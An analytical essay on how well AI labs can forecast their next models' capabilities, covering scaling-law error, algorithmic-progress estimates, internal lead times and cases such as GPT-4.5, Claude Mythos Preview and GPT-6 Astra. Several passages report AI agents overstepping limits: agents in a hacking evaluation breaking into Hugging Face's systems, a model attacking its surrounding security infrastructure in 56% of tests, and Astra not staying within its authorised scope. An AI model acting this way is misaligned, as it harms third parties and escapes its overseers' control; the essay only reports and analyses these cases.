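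ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had built it. TechCrunch calls it a "happy accident", a low-key research preview that became a huge consumer business. OpenAI could benchmark the model and talk to it as much as it wanted before releasing it in November 2022. Buck and Anders point out that outsiders who had already used chatbots built on language models were surprised too. Everyone misjudged how the public would react to a free and simple chat window. This is weak evidence about whether a company can forecast capability, but it suggests that a company could do so well and still forecast the model's effects very poorly.

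OpenAI's staff were also unsure how people would receive o1. Brown describes a big internal debate about whether people would be impressed by the maths results or disappointed that the model wasn't better at everything. Staff couldn't settle the question before launch, even though they had the finished model and its scores.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was much more capable than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies, according to Buck and Anders. But those employees were outsiders to DeepSeek. They knew what their own recipes could achieve with a given amount of compute, and DeepSeek's recipe was different. Their surprise therefore doesn't show that insiders can't predict models, although it is sometimes taken to. For that, DeepSeek's own researchers would have to have been surprised, and Buck and Anders don't say whether they were.

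### What lab staff say is coming next

Lab staff publicly discuss several possible successors to the current approach. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown claims that longer chains of thought, the software around a model and multi-agent methods improve performance further as they use more compute. According to Web Directions' interview summary, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he also sees untapped abilities in existing models. His example is an internal OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture about unit distances by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If he is right, some of the next gains will come from using models differently, and a forecast based only on the next training run would miss them.

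Ashvin Nair, a researcher at the coding company Cursor, discusses models that keep learning after training and models that need far less data, according to Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Like Brown's in the summer of 2023, these remarks identify problems that researchers consider important but don't show that anyone has a method that works.

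RL has advanced on tasks without an automatic check. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require written proofs. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people worked on it for two months, using general-purpose RL techniques for answers that are hard to verify. Brown told TechCrunch that the techniques could teach other hard-to-verify skills, and Lightman said that the company had "some leads".

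As with Q*, a small team got a striking result in mathematics and expected it to carry over to other subjects. This time OpenAI announced the result, so outsiders knew about it at once, but they still couldn't see how the gains grew with compute or how well they transferred. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were still weaker on tasks that need judgment, so public models did not yet clearly show that the techniques scale to such tasks.

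McGrew makes a stronger claim, which he calls potentially controversial. He predicts that people looking back from 2035 will see no fundamental concepts beyond transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning, though models will handle more kinds of input. If he is right, companies will face fewer surprises like the one o1 gave OpenAI's rivals, and their scaling experiments should become a better guide to what new models can do. But his prediction still allows for large refinements, such as tool use.

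Several people also think the labs now have fewer secrets from each other. Nair sees them converging on similar approaches to RL, and Buck and Anders suspect that fewer discoveries on the scale of Chinchilla or early RL with chains of thought are known to only one company. These impressions deserve some weight because such people hear a lot of gossip. But OpenAI's staff reportedly had the same impression before o1, when their rivals did not yet have the method.

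## What labs said about their next models and what those models did

When OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts in March 2023, it said it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would adopt the same goal. Registered predictions would settle much of the argument about what companies can foresee, because anyone could compare predicted and actual scores, and companies couldn't quietly drop failed forecasts.

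No leading developer, including OpenAI, appears to have published such a prediction since, though they may well make them privately. Publishing a precise forecast would show rivals how well a training recipe scales, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting evidence from METR's assessment.

Companies' public statements about their next models are looser than their private forecasts. A company might warn that some threshold is near or boast about a model still in training. Because companies choose which statements to make, we couldn't infer from even a long list of accurate ones how often their private forecasts are right.

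### Two warnings that came true

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. In biology, a model at the High level could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected upcoming models to reach this level. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High.

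In December 2025, OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking, saying it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first treated a model as High in February 2026. That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

Both warnings were correct, but neither specified a model, a date, a score or a probability. The December warning was so vague that hardly any result could have contradicted it. GPT-5.2-Codex came out about a week later and stayed below High, and that was also compatible with the warning.

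OpenAI's warnings are a weak test of forecasting because OpenAI itself decides whether they came true. It treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that they had reached that level. That is sensible safety policy, but a company that expects a model to reach High will have the safeguards ready and less reason to argue that a borderline model falls short.

Outsiders could have expected much the same from public information. In February 2025, four months before the biology warning, OpenAI wrote in a public system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that its models were close to the threshold and would probably cross it soon. In May, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a comparable risk. The cyber warning included OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises.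 Those scores had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and both models were already public.

Staff probably knew more about the timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent only a month after the biology warning, so it was very likely already testing the model when it wrote the warning. If so, part of the forecast was an early test result.

### Astra's tests

OpenAI did not learn that GPT-6 Astra might have crossed a higher threshold until it had a model to test. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

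A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers don't know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September after more tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra might have seen these flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one exploit it used two zero-days it discovered during the test. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser,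 Astra built an exploit that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened an HTML file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success against only a few. What counts as "many" is a matter of judgment, so even a forecaster who had predicted Astra's hacking scores perfectly would have had to guess how OpenAI would apply its definition.

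OpenAI's wording suggests that it didn't expect the result until it ran the tests, but staff could have privately estimated, say, a 40% chance beforehand. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. If it had confidently expected a Critical model, it would probably have met those requirements already.

The pause is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI was tightening security anyway. In July, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI staff told a security conference the week of the Astra announcement that they were slowing research to improve security.

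Four months earlier, outsiders had reason to think that a coming OpenAI model might qualify as Critical, though they couldn't tell which one or when. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a model that could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which is close to OpenAI's first condition for Critical.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

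Mythos Preview was itself a departure from trend. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. The scores come from a fit to about 300 models and aren't comparable with the public ones. To find out whether progress has sped up, Anthropic does the following:

1. Take each Claude model's best score across its settings, and drop any model that didn't set a new record.
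2. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores up to the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A slope ratio of 1 means scores are rising at the same rate as before, and a ratio of 2 means they are rising twice as fast. Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

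The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so putting the break there makes the later slope depend heavily on the length of that gap. As an invented example, suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and a new model beats the last one by 8 points. If the new model comes out after two months, the new slope is 48 points a year and the ratio is 3.2. If the company spends two more months on safety tests and releases the same model after four, the slope is 24 and the ratio is 1.6.

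The score is also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them could measure its level precisely, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. Anthropic checked the method by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new Claude model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. It concluded that Mythos Preview appears to be above the old trend, with large error bars.

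The slope ratio doesn't show what caused the jump. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos is above trend because it can make use of its extra size, and adds that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models.

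AI assistance could also have contributed. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than two, partly because research also needs compute to test ideas. But Mythos Preview couldn't have helped much with its own development, so this speedup explains little of the jump.

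If Anthropic is right about the cause, its researchers had information before the jump that outside trend lines lacked, because they knew about the advances and could test them in small runs. Anthropic has published no forecast from that stage. The earliest sign it describes came during training, when "early indications" suggested that the model would be very capable. These led Anthropic to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely.

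### A small step on the index, a large one in exploits

The index understates what was new about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 scored three models on the same set of benchmarks, and also tested how well they could write exploits with safeguards off:

| Model | Anthropic's index | Working Firefox exploits | ExploitBench (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.2% | 3.66 |
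| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% | 5.45 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% | 9.90 |

In the Firefox test, each model had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit, with the browser's outer layers of protection removed. Mythos Preview succeeded eight times as often as Opus 4.8, but it was only 2.8 points ahead on the index, or about two months of progress at the earlier pace.

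Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability. Even if the company had perfectly forecast the model's index score, it would have had hardly any warning of that decision.

### One jump or a faster trend?

In April, Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue with its next model, even though it had every benchmark score, the training logs and the people who made the advances.

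The first new evidence came later that month with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card put the model about 1.0 point above the line fitted to models through Opus 4.6, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. Opus 4.7 belongs to an older class of models and was never meant to succeed Mythos Preview. Anthropic conceded at launch that it was the weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Its score shows that the advances behind Mythos hadn't improved the Opus models by then, not that progress had gone back to normal, as people sometimes think.

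Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test. It scored 161.3, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. The slopes that Anthropic had published in April give three forecasts for a model two months after Mythos Preview:

| Trend assumed | Points a year | Forecast for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 15.7 | 161.5 |
| After a break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 163.7 |
| After a break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 170.1 |

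The old slope fits almost exactly when it starts from the new, higher level. In the model's system card, Anthropic therefore treats Mythos Preview as a one-time upward shift and calls the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration. METR tested an early version of the model and also found it roughly on trend, though METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

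The steepest trend looks wrong, but the 95% range for Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4) includes the forecast from a slope almost twice the old one. Two months is too short to distinguish a slope of 15.7 points a year from one of 28.8.

Later models left the question open. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, statistically level with Mythos 5, and was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not read it as a further change of slope. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, but that period includes the Mythos jump, which would raise the fitted slope even if progress had returned to its old pace afterwards. Anthropic and METR can therefore both be right. Still, I put less weight on the one-time explanation than Anthropic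 did in June.

### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, is the best-known disappointment. The Information reported in late 2024 that Sam Altman had told staff Orion matched GPT-4 with only 20% of its training done. It also reported that some employees who tested the model found a smaller improvement than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might not be reliably better at some tasks, including programming.

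In a podcast that OpenAI published in April 2025, the team that trained GPT-4.5 said they had set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, in terms of effective compute, and had done so. (Effective compute counts better methods as if they were additional compute.) They described test loss as predictable, but said that a lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to specify beforehand. They said GPT-4.5 turned out to have subtle abilities that nobody had specifically predicted.

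The team's account fits the evidence on loss and benchmarks well, although they gave it after the fact and without error figures. They could predict the model's loss, but had no comparable way to predict how it would feel to use or how many people would care. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman told users that it wouldn't crush benchmarks but had a certain magic to it.

How good GPT-4.5 looked depended on which model it was compared with. It scored 36.7% on the AIME maths competition, about four times the 9.3% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model. That was a big improvement by the standards of pretraining, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3%. A forecast made when the Orion project began could have predicted GPT-4.5's capabilities correctly and still been wrong about whether people would want it, because reasoning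 models had since raised the standard.

Meta made a more public misjudgment with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. In April 2025 it previewed the model, which had about two trillion parameters and was still in training, and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and maths benchmarks. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and that staff doubted the gains over earlier versions justified a launch.

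Meta's benchmark claims about Behemoth may have been accurate, since it had a checkpoint to measure, but nobody outside the company could run the model to check them. Meta had apparently expected the rest of the training to turn good scores into a product worth releasing. It was wrong, even though it was predicting only a few months ahead and had more information about Behemoth than anyone else. Accounts of what went wrong come mostly from unnamed employees, so it's hard to tell whether the problem was the model's ability, its running costs or competitors' progress.

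### GPT-6.1 Astra

A model can be as capable as its developer expected and still behave in ways that stop the release. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical level on 1 September 2026, it called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had designed a test using the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

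By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in, something OpenAI had praised its predecessor for doing. Anyone extrapolating from the two earlier models would have expected this one to behave at least as well.

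OpenAI had presumably not foreseen this when it planned the October release. Companies' scaling laws for loss and benchmark scores describe how well a model can do a task. A model that is better at finding ways around obstacles may also be better at getting around its restrictions, but whether it does so depends heavily on the details of its training. OpenAI learned whether its model did so by testing it after building it.

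## How many model generations ahead a forecast can reach

A forecast can span a large increase in compute but only a short period of time. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. The compute used in the largest language-model runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years. But OpenAI made its forecast after the run had started, with the training recipe already settled, so the forecast extended only to the end of that run.

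Forecasting two generations ahead is difficult because the company will change its training recipe many times before it trains that model. If each generation uses ten times the training compute of the last (an assumption, since companies no longer keep to a fixed multiple), a model two generations ahead needs only 100 times the compute of the current flagship, but at fivefold growth a year, reaching that level takes about 34 months.

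### How the error grows with compute

Suppose for now that the recipe never changes. The team in the earlier invented example assumed an irreducible loss of 1.60 instead of the true 1.69. Its curve and the true one continue beyond the planned run:

| Compute, relative to the planned run | True loss | Forecast | Error | True improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
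| 10 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The forecast error grows slowly, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. By the second increase, the error is larger than the improvement the team wants to forecast, and the real model would need more than 80 times the planned compute to reach the forecast loss, compared with about three times for the original run. With further increases, the error approaches 0.09, the gap between the two irreducible losses, while the improvement from each increase shrinks towards zero.

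The team can correct much of this error once the planned run is finished. Its curve predicts that loss will fall by 0.07 over the next tenfold increase. Subtracting that from the measured loss of 1.89 gives 1.82, which is 0.01 from the true value. For the model after that, the same method is off by 0.02, or half of that step's improvement. Each finished flagship therefore improves the next forecast, but forecasting two steps ahead remains harder than forecasting one.

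Errors in individual small runs also grow with distance. Lourie and colleagues work out by how much, for a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales to K runs. An error ε in run j shifts the forecast by

ε × [1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S]

Here u_j is the logarithm of the run's scale, u* is the same for the target, ū is the average of u_j over the K runs, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the u_j from ū. The formula applies to the part of the loss above the irreducible level, and assumes the team knows that level. With four runs spaced tenfold apart, a 1% error in this part of the largest run's loss shifts the forecast by 1% at one tenfold step beyond that run, 1.9% at four steps and 2.5% at six. If the planned flagship is four steps away, forecasting two generations (two more steps) past it makes the resulting error only about a third larger.

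So the gap in compute would be manageable if the team knew the irreducible loss and kept the same training recipe, but companies change the recipe between generations.

### How fast recipes change

Between generations, a company adopts better architectures and optimisers, collects or generates new training data, and adds new kinds of post-training. Researchers call the combined effect of these changes algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The name is misleading because much of the gain may come from data.

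The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as two- to sixfold. A later calculation with updated data widened that range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

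*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows why the ranges are so wide. It assumes that

capability = k ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the recipe. The slope k comes from families of models that Meta trained with one recipe each, and averages 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it matter a great deal. The Llama 2 family alone implies fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold.

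In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho raises his best guess to tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. He says he might give a different number on another day. Ho also led the 2024 study and *Rosetta Stone*, so these three estimates are not independent.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold progress a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that core learning algorithms have improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and the right settings for it. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly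 the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Some of the later models learn from the outputs of a larger one, which reduces the compute they need to catch up but doesn't by itself make the most capable models better. People often quote a threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025) alongside these, but it concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was "maybe ~4x/year", which is in the middle of the range. He described a stream of improvements that each act like multiplying compute, often by 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that he may be counting some gains twice. For example, if buying more chips lowers a company's utilisation from 60% to 40% and its engineers restore it to 60%, he might call that a 1.5-fold improvement,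 although the compute figures already include the larger fleet.

The last column compounds each rate over the 34 months that separate today's flagship from one with 100 times the compute:

| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year | Over 34 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 4 times |
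| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 23 times |
| Amodei | His own guess | 4 times | 53 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 170 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 times | 730 times |
| MIRI | Catching up | 60 times | 120,000 times |

Even without the last row, changes to the recipe could have the same effect as multiplying compute by anywhere from 2 to 730, while the planned increase in compute itself is 100-fold. If algorithmic progress is faster than fivefold a year, recipe changes contribute more than the larger clusters do. A scaling law fitted today doesn't account for any future changes to the recipe.

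### Which changes a company can see coming

A company knows some of its future recipe, because it tests improvements before it uses them. Suppose it has five tested improvements worth a factor of 1.2 each and one worth a factor of 2, and that their effects multiply. Together they are worth a factor of 5, or about 14 months of progress at Amodei's rate, which is most of the way to the next generation. Most of the improvements for the generation after that don't exist yet, so nobody can test them.

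Companies also differ in how efficient their training recipes are. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need for the same capability differs by up to 61-fold, while improvements shared by all developers added only a factor of 7.5 over the period it studied. A company knows its own current efficiency much better than outsiders do, which helps it forecast its next model. But both the company and outsiders must rely mostly on past discoveries to predict how quickly its researchers will find further improvements.

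Small tests can also misjudge an improvement that staff have already found. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A team that tested only the smaller size would have greatly undervalued the change. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, five orders of magnitude lower. Small tests can also overvalue a change. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

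New data is the hardest part to foresee. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives the example of Nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The post roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to better data (a factor of 8), cheaper hardware (6), learning algorithms (5) and engineering (2.5). These are guesses, but Ho also thinks that most recent progress may come from data. If so, the largest source of improvement is the one that small experiments predict least reliably. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues limit their method to research that holds the data fixed.

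### Targets and distances

The table combines these limits with the evidence on losses, benchmarks and emergent abilities. A forecast is "shown" if at least one published forecast of its kind has succeeded, "plausible" if related evidence supports it, and "unsupported" if no published evidence does. "This run" assumes a settled recipe and budget. The next generation has about ten times the compute and a partly new recipe.

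| Target | This run | Next generation | Two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shown: GPT-4, across a factor of 10,000 | Plausible: staff can repeat the small runs as the recipe changes | Unsupported: much of the recipe doesn't exist, and the error can exceed the improvement |
| Average score | Shown over short distances: about two points of error at up to 6.7 times the compute | Plausible: averages hide irregular tasks, but new post-training can change the pace | Plausible only as a wide range, taken from the public trend |
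| Named benchmark | Shown for a few: HumanEval and GSM8K, across a factor of 1,000 | Plausible if small models already succeed sometimes and the data stays similar | Unsupported: the data will change, and models may have mastered the test by then |
| Specific dangerous ability | Plausible: fine-tuning predicted jumps on ordinary benchmarks, two to four times the compute ahead | Unsupported: ten times the compute is beyond the tested range | Unsupported: nobody knows the data or the loss at which the ability appears |
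| Effect of an untried method | Unsupported until a small test works, then plausible | Unsupported: people who expect a method to work disagree about when | Unsupported: the method may not have been thought of |

Only forecasts of the average score remain plausible two generations ahead, and they don't require private experiments. In late 2025, *Rosetta Stone* extended the public trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper bound is more than eleven times the lower one, even though the range assumes that the trend continues. Because the past trend includes the effects of changes to the training recipe, extending it allows for future changes if they arrive at a similar rate.

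### Executives who expect no slowdown

Some people with access to private results say they can see much further ahead. Amodei told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lockwood, describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings in public opinion.

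Amodei's best evidence is an old forecast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled that he and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, first measured scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trends would continue when models cost $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion. The highest figure is at least a million times the cost of the models they measured, and the forecast covered many years. It has held up well so far, which is a better record of long-range forecasting than any scaling experiment can offer.

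But the forecast was that models would keep improving and would matter a great deal to the economy and national security. It didn't cover which model would have which ability, or when. After Kaplan and colleagues published the trends in loss in 2020, outsiders could make the same bet. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. His confidence therefore seems to rest largely on a general view that has continued to be right.

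Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar case in 2024, when many people suspected that progress was levelling off. He said that returns to scale were not yet diminishing, but that "you only get to sample it every couple of years" because supercomputers take so long to build and models so long to train (Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Says AI Progress Not Slowing Down, It's Just Warming Up*). Microsoft had a $13 billion deal with OpenAI, which gave him unusual access and a reason for optimism.

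Scott's remark explains why outsiders can mistake the wait between measurements for a plateau in progress. It is also evidence against forecasting several generations ahead, since someone who must wait two years for the next measurement hasn't seen the two measurements after that. He was right that progress wouldn't slow down. But much of the improvement over the following year came from reasoning models, and GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so his reason for expecting continued progress was only partly confirmed.

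Some private evidence would justify more confidence than the public trend does. For example, a company might have small runs of a new method whose advantage grows with compute, a large stock of tested improvements it hasn't used yet, or a record of its own forecasts from two generations back, with the results. Such evidence should produce a forecast that differs from the trend or has a narrower range. OpenAI's staff had evidence like this in mid-2024, when they could see o1's results improve with compute. They could have corrected a line that *Rosetta Stone* fitted to public scores up to the start of that September, which slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Even this advantage covered only about the next year, not several generations.

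"We don't see anything slowing down" gives no such range, and someone following the public trend would say the same. Amodei was more specific in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, where he put the chance that models would stop getting better at some point in the next two years at "maybe 20 or 25%". He could hardly have put it that high if Anthropic's experiments had already shown how the next two generations would turn out.

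## How long labs have a model before the public does

Lab employees can test a model for weeks or months before its release. They can read its benchmark scores, use it in their own work and see where it fails. When they describe what they have observed, it can sound like a prediction to outsiders. For example, someone who says in April that a model due in June will be excellent at hacking may have seen the test results in March.

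A lab employee's advantage from early access to a model ends at release, when outsiders can test it too. Anything the employee knows about the model's successor must then come from another source. Estimates of how long the advantage lasts range from a few weeks to nine months, largely because people start counting at different points.

### When the counting starts

One can measure this gap from the end of pretraining, from the first checkpoint that does well on tests, from the day staff start using the model at work, or from the day the company announces results. The end point also varies, since companies often give a model to selected partners before they sell it to everyone.

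| Model | Counting starts | Counting stops | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | First version, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | Revised version, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Results announced, July 2025 | Still unreleased, 28 August 2025 | Over a month |
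| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of a similar model, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Results published, 7 April 2026 | General release of a similar model, 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Still unreleased, 5 November 2026 | Over 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests pointing to the Critical level, early August 2026 | Start of rollout, 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |
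| Model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | Manuscripts published, 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased, 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The two rows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a single remark. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, but he didn't say which of the two versions he meant, or whether "trained" meant pretraining or the whole process. Based on this remark, Anthropic could have had the model for anywhere from two to nine months before releasing it.

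If lead time means how long a usable model exists inside the company, the best starting point in the table is 24 February, when Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. The people who trained the model could test checkpoints from before then, so their lead time started a little earlier.

Counting from the end of pretraining overstates a lab's lead, because a freshly pretrained model isn't very useful yet. It also works badly for reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 was already public when R1 came out, so R1's lead would include weeks when outsiders also had the base model that V3 and R1 share.

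Measuring a lab's lead from the date it announces a model underestimates the lead, and sometimes there is no public release to measure to. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expected OpenAI's Olympiad model to be months from release. A company may also never release the model that produced an announced result, and instead build its abilities into a later one. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, which only partner organisations ever received. On 9 June it made Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, generally available.

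*Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that in late June 2026 nobody outside the labs could buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price, and a commenter recalls that Fable had been available for only about a day. The lead was therefore longer than 15 weeks for most of the public.

### What a lead is worth in capability

At 14 ECI points a year, each month of lead adds a little over one point. If time horizons double every four months, a lead of m months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(m/4).

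| Lead | ECI points | Factor in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 15 weeks | 4 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 8 | 3.4 |

If the best public model had a horizon of 10 hours, staff with a six-week lead would typically have a model with a horizon of about 13 hours, and staff with a seven-month lead would have one with a horizon of 34 hours. A gap of eight points is slightly larger than the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. A gap of 1.6 points is hard to detect, because Epoch's refits can move a model's score by more than that.

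These figures are averages over time, and at any given moment the private advantage is usually either zero or larger than the average. Suppose a company releases a model every 13 weeks, each 3.5 points better than the last, and its staff get each one six weeks early. For the first seven weeks after each release, staff have no better model than the public, and for the next six they are 3.5 points ahead. The average is 1.6 points, as in the table. Knowing when a company last released a model therefore helps an outsider judge how far ahead it is.

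The conversion from weeks to points also fails for a model that departs from the trend, as Mythos Preview did. The lab's 15 weeks of early access gave it a larger capability lead than four points suggests, especially in hacking.

### What brings the public date forward

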